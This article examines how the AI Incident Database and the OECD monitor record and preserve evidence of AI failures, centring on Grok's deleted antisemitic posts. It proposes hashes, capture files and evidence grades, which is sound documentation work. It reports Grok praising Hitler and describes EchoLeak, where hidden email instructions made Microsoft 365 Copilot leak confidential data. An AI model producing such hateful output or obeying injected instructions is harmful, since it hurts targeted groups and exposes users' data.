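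The database records "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm", and its editors don't judge whether each one is true. They use words such as "reportedly" for claims that rest on a source, and state directly what a company admits or a court finds. The title of the Grok entry still includes "reportedly", which is reasonable given how vague xAI's removal notice was.

### Which sources editors prefer

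To create an incident record, editors need a first source, called the baseline report. Atherton and McGregor rank public documents that directly establish the event first, such as regulators' notices and court filings. Independent reporting with clear sources comes next, followed by specialist or local reports with unique facts. First-hand social media posts come last. Editors should use one only if it is the sole direct evidence and somebody can preserve or corroborate it. They should also avoid "screenshots or reposts with no recoverable provenance" where possible.

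This advice is sensible, but such screenshots can still enter the database through news coverage. Once a newspaper describes a screenshot, the article counts as independent reporting and ranks above the original post. Wired attributed its screenshots of Grok's deleted replies only to "X users", and The New York Times at first reported the fake Golden Gate Bridge answer as real. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to consider how openly a source explains where its information came from, but their checklists have no separate step for tracing the origin of a screenshot that an article relies on.

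Editors copy the full text of each report and must not paraphrase or improve it, following their guide's instruction to "treat report ingestion as evidence preservation." They remove advertisements, menus and repeated captions, and note the date they retrieved the text. The copy remains readable if the publisher later changes or deletes the page. However, news sites often show AI outputs as pictures or embedded posts, and a text copy omits those words unless the reporter also quoted them. Editors can attach an image to a report, but it may only show the company or the product.

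If later reporting undermines the evidence for an incident, for example by exposing a forged forensic report, editors should pause work on the entry or revise it. They may remove the incident if no remaining evidence supports the involvement of AI. Atherton and McGregor want editors to correct errors openly. If a record disappeared without explanation, other people could keep repeating the forged evidence. Keeping the entry online with an explanation would be more useful to anyone who came across that evidence later.

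A forged screenshot of a chatbot would not normally qualify as an incident, so the database is not a catalogue of known fakes. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system, and someone can fake a Google answer with just an image editor.

### Harmful answers that don't count

Atherton and McGregor write that a false or offensive chatbot reply, even if authentic, is not automatically an incident. Editors look for a consequence, such as a user relying on the answer, psychological injury, or the disclosure of a private detail. Repeated harmful interactions can also qualify. If nobody acts on a wrong answer, editors usually treat it as a product error or as an "issue", their term for a harm that has yet to occur or come to light.

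Under these rules, Google's advice to eat a small rock every day would probably count as an issue unless somebody had followed it. The rules keep the database from filling with every chatbot mistake. But when a company removes an output quickly, fewer people have time to document its effects, so an incident entry is less likely. A researcher cannot conclude from a missing entry that an output was harmless or that it never existed.

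Paeth, a researcher who has worked on the AI Incident Database, and several colleagues had proposed a way to record repeated failures. They called similar events involving the same system and causes "variants". Editors can group variants under a known incident, and unlike ordinary incidents, variants don't need coverage elsewhere. The database introduced them partly to collect large sets of inputs that had produced harm, and announced at the time that it would soon start indexing bad generated text. Variants are the part of the database best suited to storing outputs, but its public entry on the Grok posts shows none.

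### How the OECD's monitor works

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies on software instead of editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the daily process:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. One OpenAI model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, which caused harm, or hazards, which could plausibly do so.
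3. The models also label each article, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles, which the software chooses by the ranking of their outlets.
5. The software compares the summary with existing entries and merges those that appear to describe the same event.

The OECD says it does not independently verify the articles. If a newspaper reported a fake screenshot as real, none of these steps would likely expose it.

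The summaries can also introduce errors. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* reports "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images". That figure matches the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for all sexualised images, and the Center's study did not measure consent. The summary is labelled "AI generated", but a report that repeated its claim would still overstate what the study found.

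### Tracing the Grok posts

The AI Incident Database entry *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X* has 34 reports attached. All are press articles, including opinion columns and a round-up of late-night comedy, and none is a Grok post or an archived copy of one.

The database entry preserves deleted posts only where a journalist quoted them. The stored text of Hindustan Times' *What does 'MechaHitler' mean?* (2025) quotes the end of Grok's reply about Hitler, "He'd spot the pattern and handle it decisively, every damn time", and a post in which Grok attributed its behaviour to "Elon's recent tweaks". USA Today's *'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes users' posts about the episode but quotes nothing from Grok except the name "MechaHitler".

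A faithful copy of an article also preserves its interpretations. Hindustan Times wrote that the user asked who could best deal with "the problem of the Texas flood", although NPR understood the question to be about Jewish people. The two stored articles also differ on who wrote the removal notice. Hindustan Times credits Grok, while USA Today credits xAI, whose staff also posted from the account.

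Two of the 34 reports are versions of the same New York Times essay. The essay quotes the phrase "white kids" from the post that prompted Grok's response. The second version, labeled "AI Translated", changes the phrase to "white children" but keeps the quotation marks. Despite the label, a researcher who trusted those quotation marks would misquote the post.

The links lead to the publishers' pages, not to X, so a working link gives a reader the article, which may have changed since an editor copied it. USA Today had already updated its story. Six links go to The New York Times or the Financial Times, which both restrict the Internet Archive, so outsiders may struggle to compare later versions. The entry doesn't show when anyone last tested the links, but the stored text would survive a dead link.

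The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) covers the same episode but preserves less. It lists each article's headline, date and outlet, with a model-written explanation of why the article describes an incident. It does not include the articles' text, so if a publisher removed an article, a reader would be left with the headline and the model's explanation.

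The summary of this entry mentions stereotypes about Democrats and Jewish film executives but not Hitler, probably because it was written too early. The OECD's software writes a summary when it creates an entry, and this entry dates from 6 July 2025, two days before the Hitler posts. The software kept attaching articles for several days, including some about Hitler, but the summary seems to have stayed the same.

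| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the entry's event | 8 July 2025 | 6 July 2025 |
| Author of the summary | A human editor | A language model |
| Words of the deleted posts | As journalists quoted them | None in the summary |
| Original post or archived copy | None | None |
| Capture file | None | None |
| News coverage | Text of 34 articles, at least one abridged | Headlines, dates and outlets |
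| Model version and settings | "Grok" only | "Grok" only |

The OECD entry also mixes different failures, including Grok's comments on the Texas floods and a film clip that Grok misidentified. The software labelled one article about Grok blaming Musk and Trump for flood deaths as an incident, but labelled several others on the same subject as background information. Anyone using the entry to test xAI's claim that an update late on 7 July caused the antisemitic posts would first have to separate the outputs from before and after the update.

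Other parts of the story are in separate entries. The OECD's *Grok 4 AI Criticized for Biased and Harmful Outputs* (2025) dates from later in July. *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation and Antisemitic Content* (2025), an OECD entry from August, covers both the earlier antisemitism and false claims about pictures from Gaza. The OECD acknowledges that its software is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as a new event. Counting entries would therefore exaggerate the number of separate failures.

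Because the monitor collects stories broadly, it picked up a Futurism story from 7 July about other deleted Grok posts, in which the chatbot wrote in the first person as if it were Musk. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Hitler posts does not list that story, so a researcher looking for removed outputs should search both the monitor and the database.

Neither database reliably leads readers to the original evidence, even when an archive has it. The AI Incident Database stores Digital Digging's article about the 110,000 ChatGPT conversations saved in the Wayback Machine, but not the conversations themselves. The article omits the archive addresses of the conversations to protect the people in them.

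### What an investigation needs

The missing material matters most for finding out why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the possible causes into three kinds. *System factors* include training data and standing instructions. *Contextual factors* include the task, the tools and any malicious text the agent read. *Cognitive errors* are observable mistakes, such as overlooking an instruction, and the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

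An investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools to tell these causes apart. The logs should contain every input and output, including the user's prompt, the hidden instructions and the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact model version, non-sensitive settings and a redacted log. They also recommend that developers keep the full logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. For public information, such as a tool's manual, they suggest linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident.

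One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, and public notices describe roughly what happened. But without the email, the intermediate prompts and a record of the changes to Copilot's defences, outsiders can't tell whether Copilot failed to detect that the instructions were malicious or detected it and followed them anyway. They also can't judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

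Ezell and colleagues found that none of the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor, and AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database) contains any of the three categories of information. AVID, the most technical of the three databases, accepts voluntary submissions about weaknesses in AI systems. A weakness that anyone can retest needs less archiving than a single deleted reply, but only while the same model version remains available.

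AI Investigations goes further, stating that open incident databases hold "none" of the evidence an investigator needs. This is slightly too strong, because the AI Incident Database accepts court filings, some of which quote chat logs at length. But it is close to true for the Grok posts. The entry names the system only as "Grok", although xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 the next day and an editor could have added the version in seconds.

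Some facts would be missing even if companies had to report every incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and distinguishes unavailable facts from unattainable ones. An unavailable fact exists somewhere, but the editor can't get it. A fact becomes unattainable when, for instance, somebody destroys or corrupts the only log. The number of antisemitic replies Grok posted on 8 July is unavailable to outsiders while xAI has its logs, and it could become unattainable if the company deletes them.

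Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the database's core editing rules did not explicitly deal with this uncertainty. One of its classification schemes, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, does so by marking each technical detail as "known" or "potential" and storing the supporting passage with the annotator's reasoning. Other experts can then upgrade or downgrade the mark. When the study appeared, editors had applied the scheme to 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total.

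### Should the databases hold evidence at all?

The databases' defenders could reply that nobody designed them to store forensic evidence. *Lessons for Editors* describes the AI Incident Database's goal as making similar incidents less likely, and a summary of a failure can serve that goal without a server log. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the monitor to follow changes in press coverage, for which news articles are the right data. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the policy goal, who submits reports and who receives them as separate design choices. These choices differ between a public catalogue and a confidential investigation file, so the two need different rules.

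The defence is convincing for full logs. They contain private conversations and trade secrets, and Ezell and colleagues point out that no secure system exists for sharing them between organisations. A small editorial team could not store them safely, and keeping some of the images Grok generated would be illegal.

That argument is less convincing for public outputs. Atherton and McGregor themselves call the AI Incident Database an "evidentiary archive", and other projects build statistics on its entries. An editor can link to an archived copy of a public post without revealing secret logs or judging who was at fault. The database could remain a catalogue and still list where the evidence is, who holds it and what checks anyone has made.

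### Adding hashes and capture files

The OECD has designed a form that could carry some of this evidence. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items for an incident report, seven of them mandatory. Supporting material is one of the seven, and the form accepts links and uploaded files. The model's version and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. The form has no fields for a file's hash, its time of capture or the person who made it. The OECD plans to use the form to accept public submissions to its monitor but was still developing that process when it described its methodology.

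Hashes would be the smallest addition. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the roughly 3,300 reports in the AI Incident Database in 2024 would take up about 100 kilobytes. But editors strip advertisements and menus from each article, so a hash of the cleaned text would not match a hash of the publisher's page. Editors would also need to save and hash the original file every time. Under the current guide, they need to keep the original only after an unusually drastic conversion, and then only if possible.

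The project publishes downloadable snapshots of its full data. An outside group, such as a university, could hash each snapshot and obtain a trusted timestamp without waiting for the database's editors. It could then prove what the entry on Grok contained on that date. This would reveal later changes to the stored news text, but it would add no evidence about the posts themselves.

Capture files are harder to keep because somebody has to store and screen them. A file from a user's browser may contain login details or other people's names, and a stranger could upload illegal images. It would be safer for the database to publish only the hash, the capture time and the name of the newspaper, university or archive that keeps the file. Ideally, two institutions would hold the file in case one closes. For public posts, the entry should also give the original web address, even if it is dead, so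 that readers can search other archives for copies.

### Grading the evidence

The AI Incident Database already has one kind of confidence rating. Its *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that rates whether the reports contain enough information to classify an incident. This rating does not check authenticity, so a forged screenshot with a detailed story could score well.

A grade for authenticity could follow the same principle as the "known" and "potential" labels and describe the evidence for one specific output:

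| Grade | What it would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Someone published or submitted the output, with no further evidence | An anonymous screenshot |
| Seen live | A named person saw it on the company's own service | The Grok reply that was still up when Wired published |
| Matched | Independent captures contain the same words | A user's recording and a web archive's copy |
| Confirmed | The company admitted this output, or its records show it | Google's advice to eat rocks |
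| Disputed | Someone denies it, with their evidence noted | The Golden Gate Bridge answer |

Editors would have to grade completeness separately, because even a confirmed output may lack the instructions that produced it. Each grade would need a date, the grader's name and a short reason, so that others could challenge it.

Grading would bring the editors closer to judging disputes, which they try to avoid. They could limit the risk by recording the checks and letting readers decide. For example, an editor can establish that Google denies an incident and has released no logs, but may not be able to establish that a screenshot is fake.

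The main cost would be labour. At an hour per incident, one full-time editor would need about 40 weeks to check the evidence for 1,600 incidents. It would make sense to begin with new cases in which a company has removed or denied an output, because web pages and users' original files are easiest to find in the first few days.

Editors could also improve older entries. For the Grok entry, they could ask reporters who covered the story for the original image files and look up the deleted posts' addresses in web archives. An archived copy from 8 July 2025 would be strong evidence. A reporter's file first hashed now would be weaker, because the hash's timestamp would date from long after the posts were deleted.
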